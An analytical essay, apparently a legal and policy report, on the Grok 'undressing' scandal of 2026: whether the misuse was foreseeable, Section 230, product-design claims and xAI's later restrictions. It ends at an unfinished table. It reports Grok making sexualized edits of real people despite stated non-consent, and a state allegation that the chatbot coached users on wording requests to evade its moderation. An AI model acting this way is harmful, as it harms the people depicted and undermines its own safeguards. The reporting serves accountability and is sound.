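In a North Carolina Department of Justice press release on 23 January, Attorney General Jeff Jackson said it was "entirely predictable" that people would use Grok to harass and demean women, and that it should never have happened. He was charging that the company should have foreseen the harm, which can put it at fault even if it never intended it.

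Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday agreed, calling the users' behavior "all too predictable" and saying xAI should have dealt with it before releasing the feature. "You shouldn't wait for a car crash to put up guardrails," he said in his office's release.

The joint letter is more cautious and never calls the misuse predictable, at least in the long passages that CNHI and Social Media Today quote. The attorneys general come closest when they remind xAI that states and companies had been trying to curtail nudify tools for several years, which implies that xAI knew what people do with such software. Kelley Drye's lawyers understood the AGs to expect responsible oversight "once harmful use is identified", which is a duty to respond to abuse rather than the duty to prepare for it that Jackson and Sunday described. On this evidence, the claim that the misuse was predictable belongs to Jackson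 and Sunday, not to all 35 signatories.

Sunday's guardrail comparison works up to a point. Engineers put a guardrail on a sharp bend without knowing who will leave the road there, and they leave most straight stretches without one because guardrails cost money. Their decision therefore depends on cost as well as on predicting where accidents will happen. The comparison is weaker on intent, because most drivers who hit a guardrail have made a mistake, whereas people who asked Grok to undress a stranger meant to do it.

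Whether the misuse was "entirely predictable" depends on what xAI, or a careful company in its position, should have predicted by December 2025, when xAI built its image-editing tools into X and let anyone with an account use them. Other people's published warnings count because xAI could read them. It is easy to predict that somebody will misuse an image generator, harder to predict that strangers will reply to women's photos on X and have Grok publicly undress the women in them, and harder still to predict that they will do so on the scale of early January.

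### The record up to December 2025

Some misuse was certain before Grok could make pictures. Sexual deepfakes date from 2017, and 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) describes the events on X as "an escalation of the way it's always been". X's managers also knew about the problem. In January 2024 Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in writing that X prohibited images that put one person's face on another's nude body, as the City of Baltimore points out in its complaint. After xAI added image generation to Grok that August, people quickly used it to make sexualized pictures of famous women, according to the LADbible article *Outrage after Elon Musk's 'Grok' used to make sexual images of women* (Harker, 2025).

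The misuse that became notorious in January 2026 was already happening in May 2025. On 6 May, Maiberg (2025) reported for 404 Media, in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, that when users replied "remove her clothes" to women's photos, Grok posted pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had alerted 404 Media to this.

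Eight months later, the same thing happened to Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro. Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, she posted a photo of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she found that users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women*, Reuters). Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* describes briefly mistaking the January headlines for an old post because the two episodes were so similar.

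xAI seems to have reacted in May. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reported that after Maiberg's article Grok started answering such requests with "I can't help with that." But the refusals either did not last or did not cover enough. DUBAWA's *How X users are exploiting Grok AI’s prompt to undress women* (2025), published by Nigerian fact-checkers in late June, describes Grok as still complying with short requests of this kind. One of the altered pictures had received 121,700 views by 24 May.

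A case from June was a more specific warning. The City of Baltimore alleges that an X user asked Grok to add what looked like semen to the face of a Glamour reporter, in a photo she had uploaded. Harker describes what is almost certainly the same picture, but identifies the woman as Evie, who had told her story to the magazine. The city probably mistook Evie for the reporter, since Glamour's headline is in the first person. Evie complained that the image had been "posted publicly by a bot that was built into the app", which is the objection the AGs later made to Grok's public replies. The user had reportedly asked for "glue". In January people asked for "donut glaze" for the same effect, in at least one case on a child's face, so xAI had had six months to learn about this trick.

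The Verge's test of spicy mode followed on 5 August and produced topless videos of Taylor Swift. The Independent reported that the journalist had asked only for "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys". The test is a weaker guide to the January misuse than the cases from May, because the journalist uploaded no photo and Grok posted nothing on X. The anti-sexual-violence organization RAINN responded to the test with a statement titled *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*.

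On 14 August the Consumer Federation of America and 14 other organizations made the most precise prediction. They warned that xAI could at any moment lift its limit on using spicy mode with uploaded photos, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". xAI instead released editing tools on X, where most of the pictures showed bikinis rather than nudity. But the organizations had correctly identified the danger of combining photos of real people with a filter that let sexual requests through.

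The groups had addressed their request to the attorneys general, as well as to federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission. If the January surge was predictable, the AGs had also received a prediction of it, five months before they wrote to xAI. They could not change Grok themselves, but a letter in August would have taken little effort. Jackson and 43 other AGs did write to AI companies that month (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They warned the companies that "You will be held accountable for your decisions", but they were writing about how chatbots behave toward children, not about photo editing.

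Safety staff at X had also been warning management. One of the people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues explained that X's existing defenses would not be enough, because X typically found CSAM by matching pictures against a database of known illegal images. A picture that Grok has just made would not be in that database. xAI could therefore have predicted that X's moderation would miss much of what Grok's own filters let through.

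None of these warnings included a number. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the New York Times that earlier nudify tools "have never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Grok had, as quoted by PhillyVoice. That partly excuses xAI, because nobody had seen such a tool on a network of this size. But xAI knew X's audience better than any outsider did, and it set the daily limits on how many pictures a user could make. "Entirely predictable" fairly describes the kind of abuse, which was already happening, but it is too strong for the scale. xAI could have expected a lot of abuse, but probably not thousands of sexualized pictures an hour.

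### Foreseeable misuse and Learned Hand's rule

US negligence law covers harm that a company causes unintentionally by failing to take reasonable care. Courts generally ask whether a careful person would have foreseen harm of the same general type, and don't require that person to have foreseen exactly how it would happen or how large it would be. By that standard, the uncertainty about scale helps xAI less than it might seem to.

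Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unsafe. Those risks include misuse that a maker should expect, such as people standing on chairs. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), General Motors argued that it had no duty to design cars for collisions because nobody buys a car in order to crash it. A federal appeals court disagreed because crashes are a foreseeable result of driving. Sunday's remark about the car crash follows similar reasoning.

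Foreseeing a harm does not settle how much a company must spend to prevent it. The best-known answer comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore, and it sank with its cargo. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

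B < P × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is about to release a photo editor and could add a check that blocks sexual edits of real people. In the first month, the check would cost $2 million in computing, staff time and harmless edits refused by mistake. Without it, a wave of abuse may produce 100,000 harmful pictures. If we put the harm at $500 a picture, the loss L is $50 million.

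Suppose the company has good reason to think the chance of such a wave is 1%. Then P × L is $500,000, less than the check's $2 million cost, so the rule does not require it. If the chance is 10%, P × L is $5 million and the rule requires the check. The break-even point is 4%. A real check would miss some pictures, but at a 10% chance, preventing even half of the harm would save an expected $2.5 million, which is more than the check costs.

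The warnings of 2025 matter because each one gave xAI a reason to raise its estimate of P. By December some abuse was close to certain, and the main uncertainty was how large L would be. The rule also makes a company count losses that fall on other people. That matters here because xAI would have paid for the check, but most of the harm from not having it fell on the women in the photos. The $500 figure is the example's weak point, because there is no agreed price for this kind of humiliation.

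The AGs do not allege negligence or a product defect in their letter, nor do they make this kind of calculation. In the passage that the Oklahoma Attorney General reproduces, they tell xAI that it must "devote sufficient attention and resources" to avoiding widespread harm, which is close to the idea of reasonable care. Anyone who sued on these theories would face further obstacles, because courts disagree about whether software is a product, and product liability law deals mainly with physical injury and property damage. The City of Baltimore repeatedly calls the harm from Grok foreseeable, but it sued under a consumer protection ordinance.

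### Hindsight

Jackson and Sunday called the abuse predictable after it had happened, and events tend to look more predictable in hindsight. In a 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how the war ended rated that outcome as more likely than did those who were not told.

The same bias affects judgments of fault. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for extra precautions against flooding. Three-quarters of those who decided in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of those who decided after a flood thought the city had been negligent not to pay.

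We can reduce this bias by relying on what people wrote before December 2025. One expert told Vicens and Satter in January that he had warned that Grok was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised", but his account deserves little weight unless we can also find the warning. Even then, critics made many predictions about AI products in 2025, and it is easy to pick out the ones that came true. A fair test would also count the false alarms, and nobody seems to have done that for xAI.

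This is a good reason to discount RAINN's statement and the coalition's "torrent" somewhat. It gives little reason to discount the reports from May and June, because they described what Grok was already doing on X in response to nearly the same requests.

xAI has a better version of the hindsight argument. The abuse had been going on since at least May without getting out of hand, so the company might reasonably have concluded in November that it was a small and fairly steady problem. The surge came only after Musk's posts and a good deal of copying in public threads.

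But by then xAI had changed the conditions by adding the editing tools to X in December. David Thiel, formerly chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that this let sexual images spread with unprecedented speed. Thiel was also speaking after the event, but the point does not depend on hindsight, since a company that gives a tool to many more people should expect more of whatever people were already doing with it. If xAI was unsure how much more, it could have released the tools to a small share of users and watched what they asked for. After the first days of January, it no longer needed to predict the misuse, yet it left free image replies running until 9 January.

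### Predictable for every image generator

The second objection is harder to answer. Clare McGlynn, a Durham University law professor who specializes in image-based sexual abuse, told Harker in June 2025 that "Any new tech will be used to abuse women." If so, Jackson's sentence would be just as true of ChatGPT or Gemini, which people did use for bikini deepfakes, and the risk of misuse could not be the reason the attorneys general wrote to only one company.

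One reply is that the risk was better documented for Grok. xAI had months of public evidence about its own chatbot, on its own network, while its competitors mostly had general warnings. That makes xAI's position worse, but it doesn't show that xAI did less about its risk than the others did about theirs. To show that, the argument also needs the premise that companies knew of safeguards that were affordable (B was low, in Hand's terms) and would have prevented much of the abuse, and that xAI left them out while its main rivals used them. Jackson left this premise unstated when he said that the abuse should never have been allowed to happen.

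### Safeguards at other companies

The rivals had publicly described such safeguards well before December. In March 2025 OpenAI explained the protections around image generation in its GPT-4o model. The chatbot can refuse a request, separate software can block the prompt or the uploaded photo, and a further check can block the finished picture before the user sees it. Weatherbed's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (The Verge, 2025) contrasted Grok with Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, two video generators with protections against nudity and celebrity deepfakes.

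Siddiqui and colleagues likewise found that the biggest AI companies had typically put strict limits on making or editing pictures of people. They also reported that xAI had two or three people on its safety team, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The City of Baltimore adds that SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranked xAI last among its peers for the maturity of its risk management. The city's broader allegation, that "numerous" developers had adopted guardrails against sexual deepfakes, is less useful because the city does not name them.

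Reuters found that rival chatbots refused its test requests. When it asked the companies about the test, Meta said that its tools would not comply with requests for nonconsensual intimate images, and OpenAI said that it had safeguards and was monitoring use closely. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not reply. Without the test results, these statements would mean little, because published safeguards are not always effective and xAI also had a written ban.

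David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told Siddiqui and colleagues that most companies had at first avoided realistic images of real people, but that "now those guardrails are coming down" as they compete for users. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the largest companies had checks that worked on plain requests.

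The best evidence that xAI could afford such checks is Grok's refusals in May 2025, the August limit on uploaded photos and the restrictions of January 2026. xAI took these measures with its own product and staff, whereas competitors' safeguards might have been too expensive or too slow for a smaller company.

Some of the requests that got through would also have been very easy to catch. One Reuters reporter uploaded a photo, described it as a picture of a friend's sister, asked Grok to put her in a purple bikini and added, "I didn't ask her permission to do this." Grok made the picture anyway. Requests for "glue" or "donut glaze" are harder to catch because a filter that checks only the text may miss their sexual meaning, so xAI would have needed to check the finished image as well. OpenAI had described such a check nine months before the surge.

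## Responsibility of users and of the company

A user who uploads a photo of a friend's sister and asks Grok to put her in a bikini, knowing that she hasn't agreed, has done something wrong whether or not Grok complies. The attorneys general acknowledged, according to Kelley Drye's summary of their letter, that third-party "bad actors" were also involved in making the images, and they asked xAI to suspend those users and, where appropriate, report them to the authorities. They also wrote, in a passage that CNHI quotes, that some people had sought out nudify tools "to embarrass, intimidate, and exploit people".

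Blaming users doesn't clear the company, though. If a landlord gives a tenant's key to a stranger who then burgles the apartment, the burglar is fully guilty, but the tenant still has a complaint against the landlord. US negligence law works in much the same way. Defendants can sometimes escape liability because someone else's deliberate crime came between their carelessness and the harm. But under the American Law Institute's 1965 restatement of tort law, that defense fails if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. So if xAI was careless because it should have expected people to undress strangers with Grok, the users' misconduct doesn't excuse it.

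xAI's own litigation implies that both the company and its users may have to pay. In July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user in Texas, alleging that he had made CSAM with the chatbot. Citing a clause in its terms of service, it asked the court to make him cover the cost of lawsuits that his alleged victims had brought against xAI, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). The request is not an admission of fault, since legal fees alone could be large. But it matters only if the victims' suits cost xAI money, and one man probably can't cover that cost.

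### The company's case against users

On 3 January 2026, Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (The Week, 2026). That weekend, X's safety team said it removes illegal material, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) criticized the team for not apologizing for what Grok could do. By 14 January, Musk had also posted that Grok makes images "only according to users' requests" (Tom's Guide, *I’m not aware of it*).

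The company, by then called SpaceXSI, took the same position in November after Virginia and Oregon sued. It said that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it notifies the police about users who try to break its safeguards. It told Rankin that people who attempt to create such material "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law".

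A good argument supports these statements. The user picks the victim, usually knows whether she has agreed, and decides to send the request. The company often knows none of this. The user has also accepted rules that forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons", which xAI quotes in its Texas complaint. A filter strict enough to stop determined abusers will also refuse some lawful requests from other users. xAI made a related point in July 2026, when it sued to block Minnesota's new ban on nudification technology. According to Fortune (2026), xAI accepted that the state could ban the distribution of fake nudes of real people, but argued that the law also prohibited many constitutionally protected images.

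xAI has also acted against users. It told the Texas court that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports of child abuse material to the police. These had led to at least 244 arrests. Suspensions can do a lot of good when a few people cause much of the harm, and Fontana and colleagues traced a fifth of their confirmed cases to nine users.

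There was about one arrest for every 300 reports. That rate isn't necessarily bad, because one offender can generate many reports, some offenders live abroad, and investigations take time. The quality of the reports is a more serious problem. According to their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs in one class action allege that NCMEC said the police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because the company had left out information about the user. They also allege that a Wyoming man used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images of his stepdaughter from a photo taken when she was 11. xAI sent a tip about him in February, but allegedly included only the original, innocent photo and did not respond when the police asked for the rest. If these allegations are true, xAI made it harder for the police to find the users it was saying should be prosecuted.

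Prosecuting users also can't address most of the January pictures. SpaceXSI called attempting to create "this material" a serious crime, which is true of CSAM. But making a bikini edit of an adult was lawful in many places, and the criminal part of the Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexual acts, not swimwear. For a typical picture from that week, a user probably risked nothing worse than a suspended account.

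Even when there is a crime, the victim may not know whom to accuse. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites testimony that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. On 4 September, federal judge Donovan Frank left the Minnesota ban in force while the case continues. He wrote that Minnesota had judged it "not enough" to act against users once their images were already spreading (quoted in Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). He has not yet decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

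### The comparison with a pen

Musk posted his warning of 3 January under a defense of Grok by another X account, DogeDesigner. That account argued that criticizing Grok was like blaming a pen: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." Musk's reply, which BestMediaInfo reproduces along with the post, did not dispute the comparison.

On 14 January, Musk said that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal" when asked for images. That fits badly with the comparison to a pen, which can't refuse anything. If Grok can refuse requests, xAI has some say in which ones succeed.

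How well the comparison works depends on the kind of tool:

| Tool | Who chooses the content | Who can refuse | Who publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photo editor on a home computer | The user, in detail | The maker, in rare cases | The user |
| Open-weight model run at home | The user in outline, the model in detail | The developer, but only before release | The user |
| Assistant that returns an image privately | The user in outline, the model in detail | The company, at every request | The user |
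| The @Grok account in early January | The user in outline, the model in detail | The company, at every request | The company, when a user tags it |

A traditional photo editor is the image tool most like a pen. Someone who pastes a woman's face onto another body makes each decision by hand, and the maker of the software never sees the picture. But a toolmaker can still decide to block one kind of picture. For about two decades, Adobe's Photoshop has blocked users from opening many images of banknotes, using a detector that central banks supplied. This doesn't show that Adobe could have stopped sexual fakes in the same way, because a banknote is much easier to recognize than a lack of consent.

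With an open-weight model, the user types a few words and the model generates the body, the pose and the lighting. The developer chose the training data and chose to release the model. After that, the developer can't refuse a request or find out what people are making. Any blame the developer deserves is for what it did before release, and the claims against Stability AI are about that conduct.

A company that runs an assistant on its own computers receives every request, so it is more like an artist who takes commissions than a pen maker. No human artist looks at the request, but the company can have software check it. According to the Minnesota memorandum, SpaceX warned investors that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its AI. That is true of what people do with a finished picture, but much less true of what they ask Grok to make. Minnesota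 also points out that xAI described nudification as an editing feature that it could switch off selectively.

Users are responsible for the images they request, but the @Grok account also published the results, so xAI can hardly say that it only supplied a tool. Ashley St. Clair alleges that she publicly told Grok she "did not consent" and that it kept making sexual images of her, according to KEYT. Staff may never see a message sent to a chatbot, but xAI had put its account where it could receive objections from the people pictured, and could have made it act on them.

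The City of Baltimore goes further and argues that Grok "functions as the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool", and that the sexual content comes more from design choices than from detailed instructions. That seems wrong for a request like "put her in a bikini", where the user has chosen exactly what makes the picture offensive. The argument fits The Verge's test of spicy mode better, because nobody had asked for nudity.

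### Lawsuits by people in the pictures

On 23 January, the day of the attorneys general's letter, a woman from South Carolina filed a class action against xAI in federal court in California. Hendrix (2026) reported that she had posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X on 2 January and the next day found Grok's version of it, which showed her in a bikini.

Three more plaintiffs have since joined the lawsuit, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. A woman from Ohio says that Grok posted at least six altered images of her within two days. A man from New Jersey, who had posted a shirtless photo, found two of himself. The fourth plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. Nobody shared those images on X, so her claim is about the making of the images rather than Grok's public replies.

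St. Clair sued in New York in January, calling Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed". In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued over CSAM that they say Grok made from their photos, and the case could test the limits of Section 230 (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). The Minnesota Attorney General also lists suits by two Arkansas families and a British member of Parliament, and notes that SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

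The plaintiff in another proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it produces, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. This accusation has little to do with users because, even if they requested the images, only xAI could have decided to train on them.

Courts issued several rulings in the California and New York cases between July and September. xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the first California class action during related criminal proceedings, or to move it to Texas, where X's terms have required users to sue since November 2024. It argued that the three plaintiffs who used X had clicked "Got it" on a notice about the terms. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not shown that the three ever agreed to the terms. Pitts refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or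 Transferred*. Kim's (2026) *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that in July a judge had let the plaintiffs stay anonymous because their fears of retaliation were reasonable.

xAI did better in New York. That month a judge there declined to hold up the transfer to Texas of what appears to be St. Clair's case, as summarized in Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). All of these rulings were about procedure. None of them decided whether xAI is responsible for what Grok makes.

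### Section 230 and "another information content provider"

Under Section 230, passed in 1996, a court may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". This protection is strong when a user uploads the material. For example, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported in February that a court had held that Section 230 barred claims against X over commercial pornography that someone had posted without permission. Section 230 does not protect anyone from federal criminal charges.

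The statute's immunity covers only information provided by "another" information content provider, a term it defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same picture, so xAI has to show that it did not help create the picture, even if the user did.

The leading case on this is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2008. Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings they saw. It also had an open comments box, where some users wrote discriminatory remarks. The court held that Section 230 did not cover the required questions or the filtering, but did cover the comments box because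 the site had done nothing to encourage those remarks. Under the court's reasoning, a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not if it merely provides "neutral tools" that people misuse.

xAI can argue that Grok's editor is such a tool. It didn't require anyone to ask for a bikini, and the same software adds hats and removes strangers from holiday photos. Courts have also protected services that process what users supply. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016) the Ninth Circuit held that Yelp did not become the author of a bad review by turning users' ratings into an overall number of stars. On this view Grok likewise turns the user's photo and instruction into a picture.

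The plaintiffs can answer with an example from the Roommates.com opinion itself. The court imagined a user who writes that a named person did not steal a work of art, and a website that deletes the word "not". The website loses its protection because it has made an innocent message defamatory. Grok did something similar to innocent photos. The instruction "put her in a bikini" is unpleasant, but neither it nor the original photo is an intimate image. The images the plaintiffs are suing over did not exist until Grok made them. St. Clair's lawyers wrote in her complaint, "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation."

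xAI could point out that in the court's example the website chose to delete the word, whereas Grok's users chose the bikini. That is a real difference, and it is why The Verge's test would make a better case for a plaintiff than an ordinary bikini edit. But the words "in part" make it hard for xAI to rely on the user's choice alone. Yelp's stars also only summarized what users had said, while Grok had to invent the body under the clothes. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI, though courts give little weight to what lawmakers say about a statute decades later.

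X may have a stronger defense than xAI. If a user saves one of Grok's pictures and uploads it again, X is hosting an ordinary user post. Even for Grok's own replies, X Corp. could argue that xAI, a legally separate company, is the other content provider. Baltimore would presumably answer that the companies acted together, as it alleges in its complaint. The South Carolina plaintiff avoided this dispute in her original *Class Action Complaint* (2026) by suing only two xAI companies.

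Calling Grok a tool can also help either side, depending on the law in question. Minnesota's attorney general, who signed the January letter, argued in August that "facilitating content generation by users is all that Grok Imagine does". He was defending his state's ban, and his argument was that xAI has no free-speech rights in Grok's output if Grok is just a tool. xAI could quote that sentence in its favor under Section 230. The state's position is consistent, since a company can manufacture something without expressing an idea, but it will be awkward for plaintiffs who say that Grok is the creator.

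### Design claims after *Lemmon v. Snap*

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over the product's design. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The parents of two of them argued that Snap had designed a product that encouraged dangerous driving, because many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) the Ninth Circuit let the case continue because the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a product, and Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users posted.

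A plaintiff can make much the same argument about Grok. xAI could have blocked sexual edits of photos before Grok produced them, and the duty to build a reasonably safe product is different from a duty to monitor what people post. The attorneys general's complaints about spicy mode and one-click editing also concern design. The Minnesota Attorney General cites a 2025 decision, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a Florida federal court treated an AI chatbot app as a product for this kind of claim.

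A weakness of the comparison is that Grok's harm comes from the content of the picture, while the harm in *Lemmon* came from a car crash, whatever the message attached to the filter. Since *Lemmon*, the Ninth Circuit has rejected design claims that it considered to be, in substance, complaints about users' content. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), it held that Section 230 barred a suit by someone whom the dating app had matched with adult men when he was 15.

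For Grok's public replies, a design claim probably helps the plaintiffs less than it seems to. If a court decides that xAI helped create the pictures, Section 230 doesn't apply and the plaintiffs don't need *Lemmon*. If it decides that users alone created the pictures, a design claim may fail for the same reason as in *Grindr*.

Overcoming a Section 230 defense only allows a case to continue. Roommates.com lost its immunity in 2008 but won in 2012, when the same court held that housing discrimination law did not apply to people choosing whom to live with. Plaintiffs suing xAI would still have to prove that it broke a law or failed in a duty to them, which could be harder for the many pictures that showed people in swimwear.

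*Lemmon* may be most useful to the plaintiff whose father allegedly used Grok in private. Her complaint is that xAI supplied a product that would make sexual images from pictures of a child, which is hard to describe as a claim about publishing.

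## xAI's restrictions and the lawsuits that followed

xAI blamed its users for the images, but it also changed Grok twice within a week in January 2026. Both changes left parts of the product as they were. By November two states were suing over those gaps and over what the company had said about its safeguards.

### The paywall and the block

Around 8 January, non-subscribers who asked @Grok for a picture began to get a message that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", with a link to sign up. The City of Baltimore quotes the message in its complaint and argues that the restriction turned "a widely abused feature into a premium offering". Virginia wrote in its own lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable", OPB reported.

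Requiring payment deters some casual users, and a credit card gives the police a name to look for. But the requirement didn't limit what Grok would make for people who paid, and it applied only on X. Harrison Dupré notes in *Live Coverage*, a running timeline for Futurism, that WIRED found the Grok website was still producing graphic, nonconsensual sexual images for free.

X's safety team announced the second change on 14 January. The @Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", anywhere in the world. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms that this applied to premium subscribers too. Other image requests to the account remained limited to subscribers, according to TechSpot. X and xAI also said they would "geoblock" pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar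 clothing, refusing to generate them for users in places where they are illegal.

The worldwide block therefore covered only the @Grok account. In the app and on the website, the limit xAI announced depended on local law, so users in US states that allow fake images of real people in bikinis could apparently keep making them.

News reports made the restrictions sound broader. Bloomberg Law wrote that xAI was stopping people from using Grok to create sexualized images of real people, without limiting this to one account. DW's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) described the measures as an attempt to rein in spicy mode, a Grok Imagine feature. Officials mostly welcomed the announcement. Ofcom called it "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images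 even when told subjects don't consent*. The European Commission was more cautious and opened an investigation into X on 26 January.

### Tests after 14 January

Journalists found gaps in the restrictions within a day. On 15 January WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge reported that the app and website still made photorealistic nude images of real people, including in Britain, as Harrison Dupré records. The City of Baltimore cites a Washington Post article from the same day reporting that the app still undressed women. These spot checks show that Grok could still make such pictures, but not how often it refused.

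Reuters found that Grok complied with 82% of 55 prompts in mid-January and 67% of 43 prompts two weeks later. Reuters could not tell whether a model change, a policy change or chance caused the drop, according to The Independent, and xAI did not explain it. Chance is a realistic possibility because, with so few prompts, a gap at least this large would appear in about one comparison in ten even if Grok's underlying rate had stayed the same.

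That calculation also assumes that the prompts were independent, and some were not. In one conversation, a London reporter uploaded a photo of a male colleague, said he had been abused as a child and asked for increasingly humiliating pictures. Grok continued even after the reporter said that the man had seen them and was crying. A few long conversations like this could change the overall rate considerably.

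Six of the nine Reuters reporters were men, so the Reuters rates could overstate the risk to women if xAI was by then protecting women better than men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a later test by a male reporter at The Verge. He asked Grok to remove the clothes from photos of himself, and it did so for free in the app, on the website and in the chatbot on X. Any protection for women was incomplete, since one of the pictures Reuters obtained showed a "friend's sister" in a purple bikini.

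The public account improved the most. Reuters found that it no longer produced the same flood of images, but Fontana and colleagues found that the sexualized edits did not stop altogether.

Investigators for Virginia's attorney general tested Grok. They found its moderation inconsistent and reported that the chatbot advised users on how to word requests to get around it, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article. These are claims in the state's lawsuit, and no court has tested them yet. If they are right, the problem in the autumn was more basic than a few clever users finding gaps in the moderation.

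### Whether xAI reversed a choice or repaired a fault

xAI stopped most of the bikini edits on X within days of deciding to, so it could probably have done so earlier. That doesn't show that it had wanted them. A carmaker that recalls a model and fixes its brakes in a week has shown that it could have fitted better brakes, but nobody concludes that it chose bad ones on purpose.

US courts are wary of this inference too. Under a federal rule of evidence that most states have adopted in some form, a plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove that the defendant was careless or that the product was defective. Otherwise companies might put off repairs for fear that the repairs would be used against them in court. But a plaintiff can use the measure to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that.

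Where xAI applied the restrictions is better evidence of its intentions than how fast it applied them. A company that finds a fault normally fixes it wherever the same software runs. xAI put its strictest limit on the @Grok account, whose output researchers and regulators could see, and let the limits elsewhere follow local law. A restriction that depends on the user's country is a policy about what people may make rather than a bug fix. PC Gamer quoted Musk describing that policy in March 2026, after both rounds of changes, as "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine".

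xAI could have had a respectable reason for treating the app differently. Some people edit pictures of themselves, and a private image usually does less damage than a public one. But that is a reason for a choice, so it doesn't help the claim that the company was simply repairing a fault.

In a few of the Reuters tests, Grok said it would not make images of a person's body without explicit consent, but in most it ignored a plain statement that the person had not consented. This inconsistency looks like an unintended fault. The most likely explanation is that xAI chose where to set limits and then enforced them badly.

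### Which pictures are "intimate" in law

The geoblock made the legal definition of these images matter in practice, since it could determine whether Grok would produce a picture for a particular user. In US federal law the most relevant definition is the one in the Take It Down Act, which Congress took from a 2022 statute. An "intimate visual depiction" shows an identifiable person and at least one of the following:

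- uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or the uncovered nipple of a female past puberty;
- sexual fluids on the person's body or coming from it;
- the person engaging in sexually explicit conduct.

An AI-made picture of this kind is a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic one. Publishing a forgery of an adult is a crime if the person did not consent and had not voluntarily exposed in public what it shows, and if the publication harmed them or was intended to. The act makes an exception for matters of public concern, and it does not criminalize creating such a picture and keeping it.

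The table applies this definition to edits of an adult's photo and compares it with the AGs' letter and X's announcement.

| Edit | "Intimate" under the act | NCII in the AGs' sense | Within X's worldwide block on @Grok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
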